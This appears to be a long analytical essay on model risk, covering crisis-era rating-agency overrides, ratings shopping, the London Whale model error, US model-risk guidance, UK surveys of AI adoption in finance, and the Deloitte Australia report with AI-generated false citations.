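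Three of the four members appointed by Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought this account too broad. They named ten essential causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. The list included flawed ratings and banks' concentration in housing, but the three members pointed out that banks in several European countries had failed under different rules and managers. The fourth, Peter Wallison, dissented alone. He blamed American housing policy, which he said had led to some 27 million risky mortgages, and dismissed the criticism of risk managers as part of a "hindsight narrative", since hardly anyone had been confident enough of a crisis to bet on one.

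Wallison's objection is strong against the claim that banks should have predicted the crisis. It is weaker against the criticism of UBS, because nobody needed to predict a crisis to ask how many super-senior tranches the bank held and what would happen if the rating were wrong. The three other dissenters, who point to a worldwide bubble, explain the scale of the crisis better than the majority does. But neither housing policy nor a worldwide bubble explains why banks that faced the same mortgages lost such different amounts. Risk management explains those differences better than it explains why the crisis happened.

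### Independent validation and "effective challenge"

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. By this definition, a sound model could still be dangerous if misused, as AIG's would have been even if it had predicted defaults perfectly.

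The guidance asked banks to have their models validated by people who had not built or used them and had no stake in the result. Validators were to examine a model's theory and assumptions, keep monitoring it and comparing it with alternatives, and check its predictions against what happened. The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. UBS's internal auditors had some of the competence, but their warning did not change any position in time.

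A case at JPMorgan Chase tested these ideas within a year. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, and one of the office's London traders became known as the London Whale. In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and caused the whole bank to exceed its limit too. At the end of the month the bank approved a new value-at-risk model for the office, and the office's reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The positions kept growing and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

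A task force at the bank later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data into them by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum instead. This halved the measured movements, which makes a portfolio look much safer. For a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, for example, the spreadsheet gave 0.2 divided by 4.2, or 4.8 per cent, when the correct result was 0.2 divided by 2.1, or 9.5 per cent.

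JPMorgan had a separate group that reviewed models, as the guidance on independence required. The group approved the new model despite knowing that it had undergone only limited testing against past results. The task force found that the investment office had pressed for a quick decision, and that this may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the model's flaws. The reviewers lacked influence, and perhaps time, more than knowledge. The old model was still available, and its risk estimate was twice as high.

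There had been other warnings. A Senate inquiry counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a risk manager in the office wrote that the figures looked like "garbage". JPMorgan had several risk measures, as the better firms of 2007 did, but its managers discounted unwelcome results. The case cannot show that SR 11-7 was useless, because losses that validators prevent seldom become public.

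### What replaced the 2011 guidance

US supervisors began loosening the guidance in 2025, when the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it defines a model more narrowly than SR 11-7 did.

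The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge, including its call for independence, but they now write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, if the bank attends more closely to the model's limitations. JPMorgan's investment office, which was over its risk limit and wanted a new model quickly, could have argued that it had such a need.

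Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow the new guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A month earlier, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers feared the United States was substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence.

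The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text, code or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies excluded both as new and rapidly evolving, and left banks to decide on suitable controls. The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a chatbot that summarises their applications for a loan officer. The agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day. In July the CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

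By June, bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters story cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

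On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" following a presidential order. The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by what could go wrong and how much authority it has, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework includes testing and independent challenge, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. Examiners can ask who has challenged a generative AI system, but neither document requires the bank to have anyone independent challenge it.

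## Statistical studies: did the models fail, or were they overridden?

The SEC's examiners found that rating agencies had overridden their models without recording why, but the examiners did not report how much the overrides had changed the ratings. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) measured this for 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. The data came from one of the three main agencies, which Griffin and Tang did not name at first but identified as S&P in a later paper.

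### How far the ratings departed from the model

For each CDO, the agency's program estimated how much of the pool could be lost in the kind of rare disaster that a AAA tranche ought to survive. If the estimate was 30 per cent, the model supported a AAA rating for the other 70 per cent. On average, the model supported AAA ratings for 63.4 per cent of the pool, but the agency gave them to 75.5 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the AAA tranches as 12.1 per cent larger than the model implied, but 12.1 is the difference in percentage points. Relative to the model's figure, the tranches were about 19 per cent larger. The abstract of the published version, by Griffin and Tang (2012), gives no average and states only that the adjustments led to increasingly large AAA tranches.

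The agency departed from its model in the seller's favour in 84 per cent of cases, and its adjustments were largest where the model supported the least AAA. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest modelled AAA shares, the model supported AAA for 42.6 per cent of the pool and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth it added almost nothing. This helps to explain why AAA tranches were so similar in size although the underlying pools differed. The gap between the AAA share the agency allowed and the share its model supported was smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year and reached 18.2 percentage points in 2007.

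Overrides can be sensible, since an analyst may know that a CDO has an experienced manager or an insurance policy that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang tested such explanations and found that they explained little of the overrides. The model's figure accounted for about half of the variation in the overrides, and the manager's experience, insurance and emergency credit lines together accounted for less than 1 per cent more.

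The AAA tranches of CDOs with large upward overrides later suffered deeper downgrades than those of other CDOs. If the analysts had been using good information that the model lacked, these tranches should have held up at least as well as the rest. The paper's estimates imply that ten extra points of override raised the odds of a deeper downgrade by roughly 20 to 40 per cent, depending on which other features of the CDO the researchers took into account. The agency would have predicted trouble better by following its model. This evidence is weaker because the downgrades were the agency's own decisions. If the agency returned to its model during the crisis, it would have downgraded the tranches it had enlarged, whether or not they were in more danger than others.

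It is also uncertain whether overrides account for the whole gap. After estimating the pool's losses, the agency considered a second calculation, of the cash each tranche would receive, and a AAA rating formally depended on both. Surplus interest could therefore justify a larger AAA tranche than the loss estimate alone would. Griffin and Tang had both sets of figures for 408 CDOs and found that the gap was smaller where the cash flows left more room for a larger AAA tranche. Cash flows are thus unlikely to explain the pattern, though they may account for some of the 12.1 points.

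The agency also seems to have applied a looser standard than the one it published. Its program used a maximum acceptable chance of default for each grade. Until April 2007, the maximum used for 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the published standard for AA. Around 1 April 2007, the agency began applying the published AAA standard to most new CDOs, but it kept judging old ones by the looser standard. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none. They calculate that the looser standard added about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share, and that together with the overrides it left the average AAA tranche with only as much protection as a BBB rating required.

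Staff could also affect a rating through the figures they entered into the model. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011) compares two groups that used the same program at the same agency. One group rated new CDOs and dealt with the banks, and the other monitored the CDOs after their sale. For 355 CDOs with a first monitoring report within 180 days of the rating, the monitoring staff used correlations about 15 per cent higher on average than the rating staff had. They graded the underlying assets at least one notch lower in 37 per cent of cases and at least one notch higher in 10 per cent.

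Many pools were incomplete when they were rated, so later changes in their assets might explain some of the differences. The differences also appeared in pools that were complete or nearly complete, and they appeared before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007. Later downgrades were deeper for the CDOs whose correlation figure the monitoring staff had raised most. By the staff's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer qualified for that rating, and the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the first report.

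### Would following the model have been enough?

When an agency gave AAA ratings to far more of a pool than its model supported, it is hard to argue that the agency trusted the model too much. Investors may have thought they were relying on a calculation when they were partly relying on an unexplained judgement. Griffin and Tang therefore object to S&P's 2009 proposal to make ratings less quantitative, and argue that agencies should publish their inputs, outputs and methods.

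The results for different kinds of CDO show how much the overrides can explain. The table includes collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs that hold loans to companies. The model's figures are the actual share minus the average gap.

| Type of CDO | AAA share the model supported | Actual AAA share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOs | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 |
| CDOs made of other CDOs | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 |
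| CDOs of bonds | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 |
| ABS CDOs | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 |

The gap was smallest for ABS CDOs, which caused the catastrophic losses. By July 2009 the agencies had downgraded 79 per cent of the AAA tranches of ABS CDOs in the sample and 30 per cent of the AAA tranches of CLOs. The AAA tranches of CLOs did not default during the crisis, although they had received the largest overrides.

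A rough calculation shows that the overrides mattered little for ABS CDOs. Cordell and colleagues expected write-downs of 65 per cent of face value. With a AAA share of 79.8 per cent, the lower tranches absorb the first 20.2 points of that loss and the AAA holders bear the other 44.8, or 56 per cent of their money. If the agency had kept to its model, the AAA share would have been 71.7 per cent and the AAA holders would have lost 51 per cent. This calculation treats every CDO as average and combines two different samples, but no reasonable correction would make the AAA tranches safe.

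The models for ABS CDOs were therefore far too lenient even before anyone overrode them, mainly because of the correlation figures. Luo and Tang, at the University of Hong Kong, reach a similar conclusion about CDO models in general. They used a model with a "frailty" factor, a hidden influence that can raise many borrowers' risk of default at once. They calculate that, with enough past data, this model would have allowed 12 per cent less AAA-rated CDO debt on average. It also helped to predict which AAA tranches the agencies later downgraded.

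### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

Ratings can be too high on average even if every agency follows an unbiased model, because a seller can ask several agencies for preliminary opinions and buy only the most favourable. This practice is called ratings shopping. Suppose the correct AAA share for a CDO is 70 per cent. Three agencies make honest, independent estimates, each equally likely to be 65, 70 or 75 per cent. Each agency is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is 75 per cent in 19 cases out of 27, 70 per cent in seven and 65 per cent in one. If the seller always publishes the highest, the average published figure is 73.3 per cent, which is 3.3 points too high.

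Sellers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so a theory of this kind has to explain why ratings became inflated so much later. Skreta and Veldkamp, two economists who modelled ratings shopping in 2009, attribute the inflation to the growing complexity of the securities. Raters will nearly agree on a simple bond, so the seller has little to choose between. If the three estimates in the example could only be 69, 70 or 71 per cent, the published figure would be 0.7 points too high on average.

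An investor who knew that the seller had consulted three raters could subtract the bias. But before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, a bank could keep an unwanted opinion secret by paying a small fee to end the contract. The same arithmetic applies when an AI developer runs several tests and publishes only the best score.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that may knowingly understate risk to win business. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, or when the agencies would lose less from a damaged reputation. Competition between agencies can make matters worse. Bolton and colleagues propose that sellers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies disclose every rating they produce.

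In the example, shopping stops working if the seller needs two raters to support the same AAA tranche. The second-highest estimate then sets the size of the tranche, and that estimate averages exactly 70 per cent. If shopping was the main problem, CDOs with two AAA ratings should have done better than CDOs with one.

### Why two AAA ratings were no safer than one

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested this prediction on 2,790 CDOs with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Both S&P and Moody's had rated about 85 per cent of that amount. When both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

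Investors seem to have trusted a second rating, because they accepted about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points less interest a year on CDOs that both agencies had rated. By the paper's estimate, a reduction of 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million to the seller of an average deal, roughly three times the usual fee for a rating.

CDOs rated by both agencies nevertheless did worse. The researchers counted how many went into "event of default", which happens when a CDO breaks a condition in its prospectus, for example by missing an interest payment. Unlike a downgrade, this does not depend on an agency's opinion. The odds of an event of default were about 70 per cent lower for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies, after allowing for the year of issue and the type of assets. Also allowing for the interest rate investors had demanded reduced the difference to about 63 per cent. But only about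 11 per cent of the CDOs were in this group, and they may have differed from the others in ways the data do not record.

The researchers had detailed records from both S&P and Moody's for 716 CDOs, which they then used to study how the agencies had reached agreement. The agencies' default probabilities for the same pools differed by 30 per cent on average, and their correlations by 57 per cent. When the researchers ran each agency's assumptions through S&P's model, the AAA share differed by an average of 6 percentage points.

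The agencies reconciled these differences by departing from their own models. When Moody's model supported a AAA share 10 percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its AAA share about 7 points above what its own model supported. In the opposite case, Moody's raised its share by about 3.5 points. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had said. These adjustments fit what former staff said about the threat of losing deals. Griffin and colleagues call the practice catering, and it tended to make each agency match the other's leniency.

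Some of the evidence is ambiguous. S&P also approved smaller tranches than its own model supported when Moody's model was stricter, which an agency that only wanted to please clients would have no reason to do. S&P may have had information that also justified smaller tranches, or banks may have designed most CDOs around Moody's model and S&P accepted the sizes it received. The final sizes were on average closer to what Moody's model supported, which favours the second explanation.

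Later downgrades support the charge of catering more directly. The further an agency's initial rating of a CDO was above its own model's result, the more the agency later downgraded it. If S&P had originally judged a pool riskier than Moody's had, S&P also tended to cut the rating further than Moody's did. Once there was no longer a deal to win, both agencies moved back towards their original assessments.

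These results weaken one of S&P's main defences. In February 2013, when the US Department of Justice was about to sue it over CDO ratings from 2007, Standard & Poor's (2013) said that another agency had independently given the same rating to every CDO in the dispute. If the agencies were adjusting their ratings to match each other's, a matching rating is weak evidence that either agency was right. S&P settled the case and related state lawsuits in 2015 for $1.375 billion.

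An earlier study, Benmelech and Dlugosz's *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), had found the opposite pattern. Tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded, especially if the rater was S&P, as one would expect if sellers had shopped for ratings. Griffin and colleagues explain that the earlier study examined the securities inside 534 ABS CDOs and stopped in January 2008, whereas they followed the tranches of the CDOs themselves until June 2010. Their result held when they looked only at ABS CDOs. Both findings can be true if sellers shopped for ratings of the mortgage securities while the agencies matched each other on the CDOs. Even for the mortgage securities, shopping cannot have been the whole problem, since more than 80 per cent of the tranches that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied had two or three raters. Benmelech and Dlugosz also partly blamed overreliance on statistical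 models.

### Lenders who changed their behaviour

A model that predicts loan defaults can be accurate when analysts build it and become inaccurate because people use it. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied this in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*, using securitised subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. Investors in these loans saw a few standard facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender could learn much more, for example whether the borrower expected to lose a job.

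Suppose two borrowers have the same credit score and want the same loan, but only one has a secure job. A lender that keeps its loans will ask about the job and may refuse the other borrower or charge more. A lender that sells its loans to investors who see only the score gets the same price for both, so it has little reason to ask. In the first lender's records, borrowers with that score rarely default because the lender has turned away the worst of them. A model fitted to those records will underestimate defaults on the second lender's loans, even if house prices and the rest of the economy stay the same.

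The data fit this account. As securitisation grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors, and interest rates became less accurate predictors of default. A model fitted to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, predicted too few defaults in later years. The errors were largest for the kinds of borrower for whom unreported information mattered most. A nationwide fall in house prices would not obviously produce that pattern, although the same borrowers may also have been the most exposed to falling prices.

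More data from the old period would not have corrected the error, because lenders' checks at the time had shaped the records. Following the model more closely would not have helped either. An analyst would have had to notice that lenders had changed, as the S&P analyst who asked about Fremont's loans did, and then override the model to make the rating stricter. The evidence against S&P's overrides therefore shows that the agency used its discretion badly, but it should not count against human judgement in general.

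### The case that everyone misjudged house prices

Standard & Poor's blamed its errors on a housing collapse that "virtually everyone else" had also failed to predict. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists with no stake in defending the agency, also argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that the main mistake was in beliefs about house prices.

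One of their best pieces of evidence is a forecast that analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. The analysts estimated losses on subprime loans under several assumptions about house prices:

| House prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise by 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
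| Flat for three years, then rise by 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall by 5% a year for three years, then rise by 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood that falling house prices would cause very large losses, but they called that case a "meltdown" and thought it unlikely. Foote and colleagues conclude that investors had adequate information and sensible models of how defaults depend on house prices, but were too optimistic about prices.

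The table also shows that optimism about house prices cannot fully explain the AAA ratings of ABS CDOs. Lehman's analysts gave a combined probability of 20 per cent to the two cases with losses above 8 per cent, the level that Cordell and colleagues found was enough to wipe out a CDO full of BBB subprime tranches. Anyone who accepted the forecast and knew the threshold should have seen that such a CDO did not deserve a AAA rating. Optimism can explain why people bought AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage securities, most of which survived, but part of the explanation for the CDO ratings must be that few people combined the mortgage forecasts with the structure of the CDOs.

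Foote and colleagues also argue that if insiders had been knowingly selling bad securities to outsiders, the outsiders should have suffered most. Instead, the banks that created the securities took some of the largest losses, and outsiders who bet against the securities made some of the largest profits. But an employee can collect a bonus on a deal that later ruins the bank, so we can't infer what a bank's employees believed from its losses.

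*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, used securitisation managers' own home purchases and sales to test whether they had expected a crash. The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 securitisation conference and compared them with analysts who covered company shares and lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who expected a crash should have sold their homes, or at least avoided buying larger ones or second homes. On average, the managers were no more cautious than the comparison groups, and some bought particularly aggressively during the boom.

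Buying a house is costly and personal, so these purchases are more convincing than what anyone said after the crash. They count strongly against the idea that people in the industry generally foresaw the crash and hid it. But some of the managers may have had doubts too weak to make them sell, since moving is expensive and disruptive. Their purchases also don't show whether they thought a particular CDO deserved its rating. A manager could expect house prices to keep rising and still know that the agency had allowed too large a AAA tranche to win the deal.

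Mistaken beliefs about housing explain why so many ratings failed at the same time. For her undergraduate thesis, *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), Anna Katherine Barnett-Hart collected data on 735 ABS CDOs. She attributed their poor performance primarily to low-quality housing assets from 2006 and 2007, but also found that a CDO's performance depended substantially on which bank had arranged it. A national fall in house prices alone cannot easily explain that result, or Griffin and Tang's finding that CDOs with larger overrides were later downgraded further than others of the same type and year.

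### Is the issuer-pays arrangement to blame?

When issuers pay for ratings, everyone can see them, which is a practical advantage. If investors paid, they would want to keep the ratings to themselves, and those who had not paid would try to get them anyway. Standard & Poor's also said that it had long barred its analysts from fee negotiations and had not tied their pay to the number or level of their ratings. Even if that is true, senior managers could still refuse to pay for a stricter model, as Raiter says they did.

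*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, an article on stories.finance, concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill and judgement. Sellers issued almost no new subprime securities or subprime CDOs during the two years of the crisis, so S&P had no fees for new ratings to gain and good reason to repair its reputation. Yet its ratings of existing securities remained too high compared with market prices and other analysts' work.

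The argument shows that ratings could be wrong even without fees for new deals. It does not rule out other motives that S&P's staff described, such as avoiding volatile ratings and disruption to the business. Market prices are also an imperfect standard during a panic. Griffin and Tang's comparison of two groups at the same agency points the other way, because staff who dealt with the banks used more favourable assumptions than staff who did not.

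The cleanest test of whether ratings depend on who pays for them comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same company bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Company bonds are much simpler than CDOs, so this is evidence that charging issuers raises ratings even where raters have little room to disagree.

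Other research since the crisis mostly agrees. Griffin and colleagues cite studies that found that ratings paid for by issuers were less accurate and slower to change than ratings paid for by investors, and that ratings were more inflated for types of security that earned the agencies more. Another study found that competition from Fitch, which issuers also pay, lowered the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds. By contrast, competition from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, improved S&P's ratings. These results suggest that the effect of competition depends on whose business the agencies are competing for.

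Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the CLO market is much larger than it was before the crisis. In 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic threatened many of the companies whose loans CLOs held, the reported figures for about 8 per cent of AAA tranches no longer met S&P's modelling criteria. Some CLO managers were also trading loans in ways that made their pools look safer by the agencies' measures, much as arrangers had once designed CDOs around the agencies' programs. But AAA tranches of CLOs had survived 2008 with large overrides, and they also survived the pandemic, helped by government support for the economy. The agencies may still be departing from their models, but AAA tranches of CLOs have so far had enough protection to withstand it.

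American life insurers increasingly hold loans and securities whose ratings are not public, often from smaller agencies. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, compared such ratings with its own analysts' grades for about a hundred securities. The private ratings were between two and three notches higher on average. The association's analysts may have been too strict, and only the record of defaults can show who was right. But an insurer needs less capital against a highly rated investment, so it may want a generous rating as much as the seller does, and making investors pay for ratings would not remove that incentive.

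## Surveys and case reports: how companies adopt AI

The Senior Supervisors Group questioned banks about their models only after the losses of 2007. Two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have been surveying financial firms about AI since 2019, while they are still adopting it. The regulators also ask how well firms understand the systems they use.

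### What British financial firms report

The regulators published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It received 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, and 105 of these firms completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), had 118 respondents. Firms rated a system's materiality themselves, using factors such as how many customers it affects and how its failure could affect the firm's finances.

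| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems with high materiality | – | 16% | about 7% |
| Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

The regulators warn against reading the table as a precise trend, because different firms answered each time. Even so, the last row shows a large change. In 2024, a system that a firm had bought was hardly more likely to be important than one it had built itself. In the 2026 figures, it was about 1.8 times as likely to be important. Firms had added many minor systems, and over half of the important ones now came from outside the firm.

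In 2024 the regulators asked each firm how well it understood the AI technologies in its operations, whether built or bought. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 34 per cent reported complete understanding and 46 per cent only partial understanding, which the Bank of England attributes largely to third-party models. The 2026 results separate built systems from bought ones. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they had developed, while 24 per cent had deep knowledge of those they had bought. For bought systems, 81 per cent relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

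These figures are the firms' own assessments, and nobody tested them. Most of the banks that supervisors questioned after the losses of 2007 had described their value-at-risk systems too favourably. The low figure for third-party systems is easier to believe than the high one for in-house systems, because a firm has little reason to understate its competence to its own regulator. The label "in-house" can also mislead, because a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's language model may know its own part thoroughly but hardly understand the underlying model. Generative AI made up 56 per cent of the systems in the 2026 survey.

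The percentages also measure different things, since some are shares of systems and others are shares of firms. Ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of the respondents had ten systems or fewer. Figures for systems are therefore weighted towards a few heavy users, while figures for firms count a small lender the same as a global bank.

Outside this group, adoption has been much lower. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a government survey in early 2025 found that 16 per cent of British firms had adopted AI, and 21 per cent of those in finance and real estate. That survey aims to represent businesses of every size. Its second round, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 businesses by telephone. Whittaker (2026),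 a lawyer at Burges Salmon, noted when the financial regulators' survey opened that it was voluntary. Firms that use a lot of AI may therefore have been more likely to respond.

### Who checks a system from an outside supplier

More firms have written rules for AI than check whether their systems still work. In the 2026 survey, 94 per cent of those who completed the full questionnaire had a firmwide AI policy or set of principles, but about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54 per cent, was applying the principles of model risk management to suppliers' models. Those principles include independent validation, which American regulators asked for in SR 11-7.

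A buyer can test a supplier's system without seeing inside it, and this works well for frequent errors. A bank can count the frauds that a detection tool misses, much as supervisors count the days on which losses exceed value at risk. Rare errors are harder to measure. Suppose a supplier promises no more than one serious mistake in 100,000 answers, and the bank checks 10,000 answers and finds none. The chance of that result is 90 per cent if the true error rate is one in 100,000, and 74 per cent if it is three in 100,000. The bank has therefore learned very little, for the same reason that a few years of defaults could not show whether AAA ratings were right.

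Other methods show which inputs influenced an output. In 2024, 81 per cent of the firms using AI had such a method, and the most popular ones ranked inputs by importance. Rankings suit the models that were then most common in finance, which combine many small decision trees to score something like a loan application. A ranking of twenty facts about a borrower can alert a loan officer to a strange result, but a ranking is less useful when a model summarises a forty-page contract.

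Risk and compliance departments, which might challenge a supplier, often depend on suppliers themselves. In 2024, 64 per cent of their AI systems came from outside, nearly twice the average for all departments. This may be sensible, since a small insurer can't build its own money-laundering detector, but it means that risk and compliance staff have the same limited view of the systems as the people they oversee.

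At most firms, people still review an AI system's output before the firm acts on it. Eighty per cent of those who completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. Before the crisis, by contrast, a AAA rating alone often determined what a fund could buy and how much capital a bank needed. The protection that human approval gives depends on how carefully people check, which the regulators did not measure.

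### Pressure to use AI

Before 2008, traders who distrusted the Gaussian copula kept using it because it let them book profits immediately, and their bonuses depended on those profits. There is little direct evidence on whether employees have similar reasons to use AI that they distrust. The regulators' surveys do not show whether firms set targets for AI use, cut the staff who review its output, or include savings from AI in their budgets before anyone knows the results.

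Some company leaders have pressed their employees to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling all employees that he expected them to use it. The company would ask about AI use in performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. An employee under such a rule has a reason to use AI even where it helps little. But the memo shows only what one company asked for, not whether anyone relied on bad output as a result, and an employee might satisfy the rule by using AI where it is harmless.

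In 2024, firms told the regulators that they expected AI's average benefit to grow by 21 per cent over three years and its average risk by 9 per cent, with the largest gains in operational efficiency, productivity and cost savings. These expectations give managers a motive to press ahead, but a much weaker one than first-day profit gave CDO traders, and there is no comparable evidence that AI projects work that way.

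### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their welfare payments. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Two government departments later released correspondence that makes it possible to trace who used AI and who knew about it.

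Deloitte used generative AI for two purposes, but its client had agreed to only one of them. Deloitte proposed analysing the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT, and set out the risks and safeguards. The department assessed the proposal and consented, and the tool ran on the department's own cloud account. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist on the text. They asked the AI to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case. They also gave it the draft citations, a list of sources and a style guide, and asked it to complete and format the citations.

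Deloitte described this to the Department of Finance as "publishing related tasks", but a program that completes a citation has to supply whatever is missing. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages, and neither book exists. It cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that appears not to exist. Another error affected the evidence for a recommendation as well as the footnote. The report gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a recommendation about the system's design, although, according to the journalist who raised the errors, the article argued against making welfare too conditional.

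Deloitte gave two different accounts of the checking. On 2 September 2025 it told the Department of Finance that the whole team had been trained to compare AI output with the sources, and that a review in line with this training had corrected some errors and missed others. On 14 October the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) in Australia apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The second account is more credible because it is a more damaging admission. In either case, references to books that do not exist got through, so training and a written policy did not ensure that someone looked them up.

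The client department could see the finished report but not how Deloitte had produced it. It learned of the errors on 22 August, seven weeks after the report's date, when a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, wrote back that "at no point" had Deloitte attributed the errors to generative AI. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked for the final instalment back. Deloitte refunded it, a little over A$97,000, or about 22 per cent of the original contract.

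Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed what the firm called an independent review. The review led to corrections in the citations and the court summary, and Deloitte told the department that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. These may well be sound, but the review was not independent in the sense that bank regulators use for validation, because a firm that has been paid for a report has an interest in upholding its conclusions. Deloitte also added a note on its methods that recorded the agreed tool for analysing code. It did not mention the tools that had caused the citation errors in its letter about the changes.

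The false references were much easier to detect than flaws in an ABS CDO, since anyone with a library catalogue could have found one in minutes. But the department was still like an investor who trusts a rating, because it had paid an expert firm partly so that it would not need to check. The code analysis would have been far harder to verify, and nobody has shown that it was wrong. The case came to light because an outsider could easily recognise its errors, so it can't indicate how common less visible errors are.

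### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

Relying on AI can leave people unable to explain results that are correct. For this reason, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee of 99 researchers writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problems or the field. Such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference or suggest what to study next.

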